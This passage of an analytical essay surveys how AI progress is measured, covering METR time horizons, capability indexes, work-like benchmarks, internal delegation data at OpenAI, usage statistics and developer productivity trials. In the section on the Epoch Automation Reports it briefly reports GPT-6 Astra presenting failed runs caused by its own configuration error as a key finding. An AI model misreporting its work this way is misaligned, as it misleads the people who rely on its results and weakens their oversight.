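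METR agrees that its human times are probably longer than an expert's would be, because its contractors lack context. ErnestScribbler found a bias in the opposite direction. METR averages only the successful attempts, and accounting for the failed ones raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. Witkin also expected the margins of error to be enormous if they included uncertainty about human times, but in ErnestScribbler's analysis they widened by 14%.

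Defenders of the chart often reply that errors in the human times would change every horizon by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. Witkin answers that the errors may be uneven. Specialists might save little time on short tasks and a lot on long ones, in which case the trend would be slower than METR reports. If a specialist needed one minute for a one-minute task but only one hour for an eight-hour task, with the advantage growing steadily in between, the two tasks would be 5.9 doublings apart instead of 8.9. Growth would still be exponential, but a seven-month doubling time would become 10.6 months.

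Uneven errors in task times can also make the trend look too slow. METR watched recordings of people at work and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Removing this overhead would shorten short tasks proportionally more than long ones, so measured horizons would grow faster. Kwa and colleagues suspect the opposite error on SWE-bench Verified, where horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks for models released in 2024. The estimated times for the easier SWE-bench repairs may be too low, which would make the trend look too fast. The doubling time depends on how accurately people time short tasks relative to long ones, and METR has not yet shown that its own times are accurate enough for this.

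Nguyen and Fithian raise a different problem, which would remain even if every human time were exact. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the models' results and compared it with the time people needed. Difficulty generally rose with human time, but it hardly increased between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the reason may be that people spend time reading instructions, which would make easy tasks take longer without making them harder for a model.

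Nguyen and Fithian's corrected curve changed the horizons of several models in the 2 to 15 minute range, in some cases by more than METR's margin of error, but the trend was still exponential. They also estimated each model's general ability without converting it into human time. When they rescaled these estimates to fit METR's chart, the results almost matched it. So the chart may be a good record of ability on software tasks even where its hours are not literally correct.

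The shortage of long tasks is the criticism that METR and its critics agree on. METR said in January that extending its measurements was a priority, and the November suite is the result. But Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty may not rise with the time humans take on longer tasks the way it did on shorter ones. METR would have to check this again for each extension, and the check is hardest where the human times are estimates.

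### Converting index points into hours

Many models have a capability index but no measured horizon. Since Ho and colleagues found that the ECI closely tracks the logarithm of the horizon, it is tempting to calculate one from the other. GPT-4 has an ECI of about 126 and a Time Horizon 1.1 reading of 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5 has an ECI of 150 and a reading of 214 minutes. The horizon doubled nearly six times over those 24 points, or about once every 4 points:

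estimated 50% horizon = 214 minutes × 2^((ECI − 150)/4)

Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year and METR's latest doubling time together imply almost the same rate, 4.2 points per doubling. The rate varies more between individual pairs of models. The horizon doubled over the 5.3 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, but between o3 and GPT-5 it rose at one doubling per 3.5 points.

For Claude Fable 5, with an ECI of 162.5, the formula gives 31 hours. Using 5 points per doubling would give 20 hours, and 3.5 would give 42. The uncertainty grows quickly beyond the models METR has measured. For a future model with an ECI of 180, the same two rates give about 230 and 1,360 hours. Even that range assumes that the rate stays constant as ECI rises, and Nguyen and Fithian found that the relation between time and difficulty bends among tasks of under half an hour.

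The formula applies only to the ECI. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) cites a trend of 29 points a year in Anthropic's AECI. At 4 points per doubling, horizons would grow about 150-fold a year, but METR measures about tenfold growth. Anthropic's recent models may have improved unusually fast, but the score gaps between strong models are also larger on the AECI than on the ECI.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) examines horizons that forecasters extrapolated from ECI scores. One extrapolation put the best models' 80% horizon on 1 September at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own staff's work. Much of that gap must come from differences between METR's tasks and OpenAI's, but the extrapolation also looks too high compared with METR's own measurements. The longest horizon METR measured in November was 27 hours at 50% success. If the ratio between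 that model's 50% and 80% horizons were the same as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon would be about five hours.

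## Success on real work, judged by people

METR wrote or collected most of its tasks to test models. People can also judge a model on work that somebody needed anyway, such as a repair to a live program or a chart for a forthcoming article, and hold the result to the standard they would set for a colleague. This measure comes closest to what an employer wants to know, but it is slow and expensive because a qualified person has to examine every result.

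A benchmark task usually comes with everything the model needs and a scoring rule that its makers can apply consistently. An employee has to find much of the context in old files and past decisions, and a manager may reject the result for reasons nobody wrote down beforehand. People cite some benchmarks as evidence about jobs because they imitate work closely, but even these benchmarks leave out some of these difficulties.

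### Benchmarks that imitate work

Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GDPval in 2025. Professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Other professionals in the same occupation compare a model's result with a human's, without knowing which is which. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 48% of comparisons. GPT-5.2 reached 71% in December 2025, and GPT-5.4 reached 83% in March 2026.

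The Remote Labor Index contains 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare a model's version of each project with the freelancer's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the model's version to be at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the highest rate so far, 15.8% (38 projects), for Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%.

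GDPval and the RLI both use human judges and a professional's work as the standard, but GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professional in 71% of comparisons on GDPval and on only 2.5% of projects in the RLI. GDPval asks mostly for documents, spreadsheets and slides, while many RLI projects require a 3D model, a video or a piece of music. Models did no worse on RLI projects that took freelancers longer, so length is not the obstacle. Models can't yet reliably transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. For this reason, the Center for AI Safety does not calculate a time horizon from the RLI.

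The best automation rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in under eight months. Some of that rise may come from a better test setup. The newer models worked on a desktop with more than 30 professional applications and had up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised each result so that the first could revise it. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because it costs more to run.

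The RLI team tried to replace the human evaluators with an agent that opens both versions and decides whether a client would accept the model's. They adjusted this automatic judge until it passed about 3% of older models' work, as people had. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as people did, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, more than twice as many. It still ranked the models in almost the same order as people did, so it was reasonably good for comparing models, though unreliable for estimating how much work a model could do.

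Such a judge can miss serious flaws. In one project, a client wanted a redesigned bathroom, with a floor plan and realistic pictures. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. An evaluator could discover this only by opening the 3D file in the right software, which is still difficult for agents.

Neither benchmark puts a model in the position of an employee. The RLI's clients already had the work they had paid for, so nobody was waiting for the model's version or available to answer its questions. Each benchmark's makers also choose which kinds of work to include. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy, since AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in eleven fields, including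 chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first on it, despite doing badly at software engineering.

### Code that passes its tests

Software is the easiest place to compare automatic tests with human judgement, because an experienced developer can review the same code that the tests check. In a small comparison of this kind in August 2025, METR had an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to use. The code that passed would have needed about 26 minutes of a person's work on average to fix problems such as missing tests and poor formatting.

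A larger study by Whitfill, Wu, Becker and Rush of METR, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, followed in March 2026. A pull request (PR) is a proposed change to a project's code that the project's maintainers can merge or reject. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests. They said whether they would accept each one and, if not, whether the main problem was that it failed to do its job, broke other code or fell short on quality.

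Maintainers can be inconsistent, so Whitfill and colleagues also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had in fact merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. Whitfill and colleagues therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%:

adjusted score = share of the model's changes accepted / share of merged human changes accepted

For example, if maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the benchmark's tests. On average, the adjusted scores were about 24 percentage points below the automatic ones.

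OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified had found tests that rejected working fixes. Maintainers found code that passed the tests but was not good enough to use. A score on the benchmark can therefore understate a model's ability to fix bugs and overstate how often its fixes are usable.

The study does not show that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code, because they had one attempt and no comments, whereas a human contributor normally receives comments and revises the work. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the rejection rate may be lower for current ones. Across successive models, the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic scores, but Whitfill and colleagues consider this difference only suggestive.

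### The Epoch Automation Reports

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. In February 2026 one of its senior researchers, Anson Ho, tried to hand over several of his regular tasks to AI, and it failed all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the organisation expanded this trial into the Epoch Automation Reports. The tasks are ones that staff do regularly, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project, and the model has to gather context and use tools as an employee would. Each task has a rubric listing the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet.

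In the October round, which covered six models and five categories of task, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, meeting an average of 65% of the rubric's requirements. Epoch AI would hand over a task only if a model met all of them, and Hong and colleagues report that Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every one of these results if an employee had submitted it.

If a model meets 13 of a rubric's 20 requirements, someone has to check all 20 to find the seven failures before repairing them. The unmet requirements may also be the hardest. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

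A rubric score is also a poor predictor of when a task will become automatable. If a model meets each of 20 requirements 95% of the time, independently of the others, its average score is 95%, but it produces a fully acceptable result only 36% of the time. At 99% per requirement, it does so 82% of the time. A small improvement near the top of the scale can therefore make a task worth handing over to the model. Epoch AI removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its own work.

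Some of the failures would be hard to detect from the finished work alone. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's visual style but still produced a cluttered graphic, while a human designer made a simple one. Models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement.

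The two leaders in October were also close on the ECI, with GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Fable 5.1 at 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Their successors were again almost level on the index in November, but no longer on the office tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models in that round met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

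A 17-point difference on a small set of tasks from one organisation does not establish that Fable 5.2 is better at office work in general. The same two models rank in the opposite order on GDPx.

Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. This is another reason to keep human graders, because a model that misses faults in its own work is likely to miss similar faults in the work of another copy of itself.

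### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI has far more data on real work than Epoch AI, because its researchers give tasks to coding agents all day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) measures how these agents change the company's research. Its best-known figure is that in October, agents working without human intervention completed 46% of tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

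OpenAI used an AI agent to grade results, whereas Epoch AI had a person grade each one. OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (2026), from September, describes this "agentic classifier", which decides from the available records whether a task succeeded. It counted only tasks whose real outcome it could find and left out uncertain cases. If those were mostly poor results that researchers abandoned, the success rates would look too high. The November comparison uses an updated version of the method, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes.

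The RLI's automatic judge scored newer models too high, and OpenAI's classifier could make similar errors. Part of the rise from March to October would then come from those errors. The risk is probably smaller at OpenAI, because its classifier uses evidence of what happened to the work and does not have to assess a video or a building plan directly.

Success rates also depend on whether they include tasks where a person intervened. In the September data, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one intervention from a researcher. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is compatible with a 35% success rate on shorter tasks, because the intern may have help and the 35% counts only successes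 without it.

#### How the choice of tasks affects the result

Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and their choices can change the success rate even if the agents do not improve. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running and serving models. If these were the only two kinds of task and monitoring rose from 10% to 40% of the total, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% without any improvement on either kind.

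The bias can also run the other way, because researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that among individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the share who submitted at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI cautions that the figures do not isolate changes in capability. Sorting tasks by the time they would take a person corrects for their length but not for other kinds of difficulty.

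Evaluators could remove this bias by giving each new model the same saved sample of delegated tasks. But the sample would gradually become a benchmark, with tasks that no longer reflect current work and answers that later models might have seen.

#### Inputs, process and outputs

OpenAI also tracks the inputs to its research, how researchers work and the outputs. The inputs grew much faster than the success rate. Between mid-August and October, the median researcher's daily agent use, valued at public prices, rose from just over $600 to $2,400, and use at the 90th percentile rose from about $7,000 to $23,000. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. These figures show how heavily researchers rely on agents, but hours spent on a failed attempt raise them as much as hours spent on a successful one.

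The evidence on process includes researchers' opinions. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would, hypothetically, give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep frontier agents. In interviews, researchers still criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop". According to The Rundown AI, the researchers credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra.

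To measure output, OpenAI tracks lines of code changed, research experiments and its own version of the ECI. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing capacity had also grown. Lines of code and experiments measure quantity, and a capability index has the same limitations as benchmarks. The success rate on delegated tasks is the most direct evidence OpenAI reports of whether agents do usable work.

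### Time horizons inside OpenAI and Google

Naam used internal data from OpenAI and Google to challenge popular forecasts of AI progress. The Google figure comes from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. The published ratios imply that agents had an 80% time horizon of about 12 minutes on OpenAI's internal work and about 9 minutes on Google's, meaning they reached 80% success only on tasks that would take a person about that long. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a computer has to score them, and that forecasts based on benchmarks exaggerate what agents can do in a real workplace.

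The size of the exaggeration depends on the forecast. Forecasters extrapolated horizons from the ECI scores of comparable models, and these were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, were 111 and 114 times as long as the two companies' internal horizons. The largest ratios, 133 and 177, come from an extrapolated horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model from any company on 1 September.

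METR measured none of these extrapolated horizons. The conversion that fits earlier models, one doubling of the horizon for every 4 ECI points, would give GPT-6 Astra a 50% horizon of 57 hours. The longest horizon that Kinniment and colleagues measured was 27 hours at 50% success. Assuming GPT-5's slope, that corresponds to about five hours at 80%, which is still 25 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The extrapolations widen the gap, but most of it would remain if forecasters used only METR's measurements.

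#### Why the gap is smaller at 50% success

OpenAI's two bands of tasks allow a rough check at other success rates. The table below comes from fitting METR's kind of curve to the two published success rates for each month, treating each band as a single task length in the middle of its range (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
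| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 80% horizon for October, 16 minutes, is close to the 12 minutes in Naam's comparison. That is reassuring because the curve was fitted to only two points, both far above 16 minutes. At 50% success, METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the internal horizon, roughly half the gap at 80%.

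The measured pace of progress also depends on the success rate used. The implied 50% horizon doubled in about five months, not much slower than the 3.6 months METR measured. The implied 80% horizon rose by only about a third in seven months. Naam likewise found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. Agents became much more likely to complete long tasks but still failed at many short ones. The slow growth at 80% matters more to someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised, while the 50% horizon may be the better guide for someone who can check the result and try again.

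#### Three objections to the comparison

The choice of index accounts for little of the gap, even though the ECI covers mathematics and general knowledge as well as programming. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 164 on software engineering alone, compared with 166 overall. At 4 points per doubling, using the software engineering score shortens the predicted horizon by 29%, which would reduce a 33-fold gap to about 23-fold. But it would lengthen the prediction for Claude Fable 5.1, which scores 167 on software engineering and 164 overall.

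If Anthropic is far ahead, data from OpenAI and Google would understate what the best agents can do at work, but this could explain a factor of about four at most. It could affect the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare the best model from any company with internal data from those two. It does not affect the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare internal data with predictions for matching models, and the first pair is about four times the second.

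Anthropic has not published comparable data. It estimates that the share of its AI research and development led by Claude rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. According to The Rundown AI, leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The estimate cannot be converted into a rate of unassisted success. Fable 5.2's strong result on Epoch AI's tasks makes a lead on real work plausible, but Epoch AI tested that model more than two months after the date of the 26.7-hour extrapolation.

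The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. A researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that does not exist or to make an unworkable idea work, and nobody could succeed. METR's suite contains few such tasks, because METR takes most of its human times from people who completed the tasks. If 30% of the tasks in each of OpenAI's bands were impossible, agents would have succeeded on 66% and 50% of the possible ones in October. The implied 80% horizon would rise nearly fivefold, from 16 minutes to 78, and the implied 50% horizon would rise about two and a half times.

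Nobody outside OpenAI knows what share of the tasks were impossible. The share must vary by kind of work, since agents succeeded on 79% of monitoring tasks, which means at most 21% of those could have been impossible. But even a modest share makes an 80% horizon hard to interpret. In the merge study, maintainers accepted only 68% of human-written changes that projects had already merged. By that standard, the people who wrote those changes would not have reached an 80% success rate on tasks of any length.

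The estimates may also differ in whose time they count. METR times contractors who are new to a project, while an estimate for OpenAI's internal work may assume a researcher who knows the code. On METR's own repairs, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If the same ratio held at OpenAI, a task that takes its researchers 12 minutes would take a contractor 1 to 3.6 hours. METR's five hours would then be 1.4 to 5 times the internal horizon, instead of 25 times.

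Naam's data are therefore good evidence that a horizon on METR's chart shouldn't be read as the length of job an agent can safely do alone inside a company. They are weaker evidence that agents are 33 times less capable than METR's tests suggest, because much of that ratio could come from impossible tasks and from the contractors' lack of context. OpenAI could find out how much by having its researchers attempt a random sample of the delegated tasks and recording how long they take and how often they fail.

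## Usage, spending and productivity

A grader can judge whether a model's work is acceptable, but not whether anyone wants it. Economic measures address that question. There are at least four, though analysts often treat them as one: how many people use a model, how much they use it, what they pay, and what they produce as a result. Each can rise without the others. If a firm gives all its staff a chatbot and they only ask it for restaurant tips, the number of users rises but the firm's output does not.

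### Users, tokens and revenue

OpenAI said in September 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and that its work and coding products, ChatGPT Work and Codex, had more than 35 million, according to Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026).

The number of distinct people is probably lower. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points to a footnote in OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT. The company counted people who logged in by their accounts and everyone else by browser cookies, so one person with two accounts or two devices could be counted twice. Outsiders don't know how large the difference is, or whether OpenAI still counts this way. OpenAI also counts different things in different announcements. CTV News reports that the billion active users it celebrated in July included users of all its products, not only ChatGPT.

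OpenAI reported earlier in 2026 that its API, through which other companies' software uses its models, was processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute, or about 22 trillion a day. However, tokens are a poor measure of work done. If a reasoning model writes 10,000 tokens to answer a question that an older model answered in 100, the count rises a hundredfold but the customer still gets one answer. Hours of use have a similar weakness. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, but that average includes sessions that failed.

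ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and more than 100 million people pay for it, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites Bloomberg. In February, OpenAI had 900 million weekly users, including more than 50 million individual subscribers and more than 9 million paying business users. Since then, the number of weekly users has grown by about a third, and the number of paying users has grown by about 70%, or doubled if the latest figure leaves out business users.

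Revenue is distributed differently from users. OpenAI's business customers brought in more than 40% of its revenue in the spring, although paying business users made up only about 1% of its audience in February. Revenue also depends on price, so a price cut can reduce it while use goes up. OpenAI seems to be changing which measure it prioritizes. Radar Digital relays a Bloomberg report that its president, Brockman, told employees to prioritize a metric based on the present value of future revenue over the number of active users.

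More detailed datasets show what people use models for, but each covers only part of the market. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) warns that its figures understate use at work and in education. The table below lists the main sources.

| Data | What they cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's consumer usage data | Messages on ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans | Codex, and ChatGPT's business and education products |
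| Anthropic's Claude Code study | About 400,000 interactive sessions, October 2025 to April 2026 | Non-interactive sessions, and what became of the work |
| Anthropic Economic Index | Samples of Claude use, sorted by occupational task | Other companies' models, and the value of the results |
| OpenRouter's token shares | Requests that developers send to many companies' models through one service | Requests sent directly to the model companies, and chat apps such as ChatGPT |
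| Company revenue | Payments from subscribers and businesses | Free use, and any benefit to customers beyond the price |

Message data can reveal changes that a count of users would miss. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) analysed more than 800,000 messages from American users and found that 16.8% of the work-related ones concerned tasks from another occupation, such as a marketer trying to fix a website. The messages show that people attempt such tasks, but not whether they succeed.

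Anthropic estimated what each Claude Code task would cost on a freelance marketplace and found that the average rose by 27% in about six months. It calls these estimates coarse and uses them mainly to compare tasks over time. A model identified each task from its transcript, so the increase could partly reflect how the transcripts were written.

### Why people don't always use the best model

A company can gain more from a cheaper model than from a more capable one. Suppose that a completed task is worth $1 to the company and a failed one costs nothing to discard. A leading model completes 95% of tasks and costs 50 cents per attempt, while a cheaper model completes 90% and costs 5 cents. The company gains an average of 45 cents per attempt from the leading model and 85 cents from the cheaper one. The leading model is the better choice only if each failure costs the company more than $8.

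Many American companies have chosen Chinese models with downloadable weights, although the best of these are some months behind the leading closed models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) describes a congressional report that names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The report says companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and effective. It also recommends barring the models from federal contract work, which would reduce their use without changing what they can do. Nobody can measure their full adoption, because a company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers need not report it.

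Usage figures can miss progress when a developer restricts access to a model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. It cited a large increase in the model's hacking ability. A ranking by number of users would have put Mythos Preview below much weaker models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June, so anyone who followed progress through public usage would have noticed the advance about two months late.

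Usage also depends on habit and trust. Claude Code asks its user to approve each action by default, but users can turn this off. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users let the agent do everything without asking in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from checking every step in advance to stepping in when something went wrong. Part of the difference may arise because people who distrust the agent are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

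A product that works inside software a company already uses also has an advantage over a slightly better one that requires new contracts and security checks.

### How long agents run in practice

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works in one turn, from when it starts until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasts longer than about 42 minutes. METR had estimated a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time.

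The horizon measures human working time, while Anthropic's 42 minutes is the agent's own working time, so the gap between them does not show that people use only a seventh of the model's ability. If the agent works seven times as fast as a person, a 42-minute turn covers 4.9 hours of human work, and the apparent gap disappears. How much faster the agent works varies by task, since an agent must wait as long as a person for a slow test to run.

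The two figures also describe different situations. METR chooses the tasks in its tests, whereas Claude Code's users choose their own, most of which are small. A long turn counts toward the Claude Code figure whether or not it succeeds. METR's tests also have no user to ask for clarification, while Claude Code does stop to ask, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

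Turn length can change without any change in the models. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat. Anthropic suggests that the decline came from a different mix of sessions, as the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and from people returning from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work. The median hardly moved throughout, so it gave no sign of progress even while the 99.9th percentile nearly doubled.

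Anthropic still argues that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could work more independently than people let them. Its main evidence is that the longest turns grew smoothly, whereas they should have jumped when new models came out if ability alone set their length. This is suggestive, but users switch to new models gradually, which would also smooth out a jump. Anthropic also reports that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The staff gave the agent more freedom and got better results, although better models could have caused both changes.

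### Trials of developers' speed

Unlike usage data, a randomised trial can show what people would have achieved without the model, because chance decides who may use it or for which tasks. METR ran the best-known such trial between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they intended to do on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

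METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI had shortened tasks by 18% for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, and by 4% for the 47 new ones. The intervals run from 38% shorter to 9% longer for the first group and from 15% shorter to 9% longer for the second, so both are consistent with no effect. METR considers these figures unreliable estimates of the real effect, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

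Some developers declined to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. Leaving out such tasks can greatly lower the measured saving. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would shorten six of them by 10% and the other four by 80%, an average of 38%. If the developer submits only the first six, the measured saving will be 10%.

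METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept tasks without AI. Working time had become hard to define. A developer who starts an agent on one task and works on another while waiting could reasonably count an hour of this in full toward each task or split it between them, and that choice could change the measured effect of AI by a factor of two. METR judged this problem less severe than the selection of people and tasks, but it will grow as more developers run several agents at once.

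An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to estimate how much of the speedup the selection had hidden. It starts from an overall speedup of 6% and reaches 20% under assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a large effect, so the author does not offer 20% as a best guess. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but gives no firm figure.

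METR has since tried surveys, which avoid having to persuade people to work without AI. In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) asked people separately how much AI had increased their speed and the value of what they produced. The two can differ if people use the time they save on work they would not otherwise have thought worth doing. METR describes such surveys as useful but flawed, because respondents struggle to answer complicated numerical questions accurately. Participants in the first trial were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster or slower, which is a good reason for caution.

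### From code to finished software

Studies of companies and public code cover far more people than METR's trials, but they do not assign AI at random. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month.

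He et al. estimated how much of this came from AI by comparing each developer's output before and after first using it, then subtracting the change among coworkers whose use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at about the same time, so it could have come from AI or from something else. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and most of the remaining gain went to heavy users. Light users gained nothing. He et al. caution that productive developers may simply use AI more.

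The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, whereas Goodhart's law would predict that pull requests may shrink when a company rewards their number. The increase in output did not come mainly from developers working more days, and the share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat. But the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Both the reviewers and the study could have missed faults that take months to appear.

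From July 2025 to April 2026, the company's monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. If METR's horizon doubled every 131 days over the same period, it grew about fourfold. Estimates of progress over those nine months could therefore range from 1.7-fold to twentyfold, depending on the measure.

Pull requests are still an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, through to finished releases. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. Developers who adopted every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote about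 17 times as many lines of code. They also made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effect by the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort needed at the next. This means that more code is a poor substitute for more reviewing. A simplified version of their model, with equal weights, shows how strong the limit is:

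Y = (½X^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3)

If AI doubles the amount of code and human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage rises by 21%. If AI makes the amount of code unlimited, the total rise is only 26%.

Even a released app may not benefit anyone. Demirer and colleagues found that more new apps have appeared on four large marketplaces since mid-2025, though the increase was small on some. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them, and the data can't distinguish these explanations. The data also omit software that companies build for themselves, which could provide much of the benefit.

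Older tools had smaller effects. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Who is using AI to code?* that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States but had raised developers' quarterly output of code by only 3.6%. The share of work AI does is therefore a poor guide to how much extra work gets done. If a model writes a function that a developer would have written in the same time, AI's share rises but total output stays the same.

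These studies disagree partly because they looked at different kinds of code. A study by He and colleagues found that adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022, but by 12% in older ones, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. METR's first trial used mature projects that the developers already knew well, where AI was less useful.

### Do tests overstate ability, or does adoption lag behind it?

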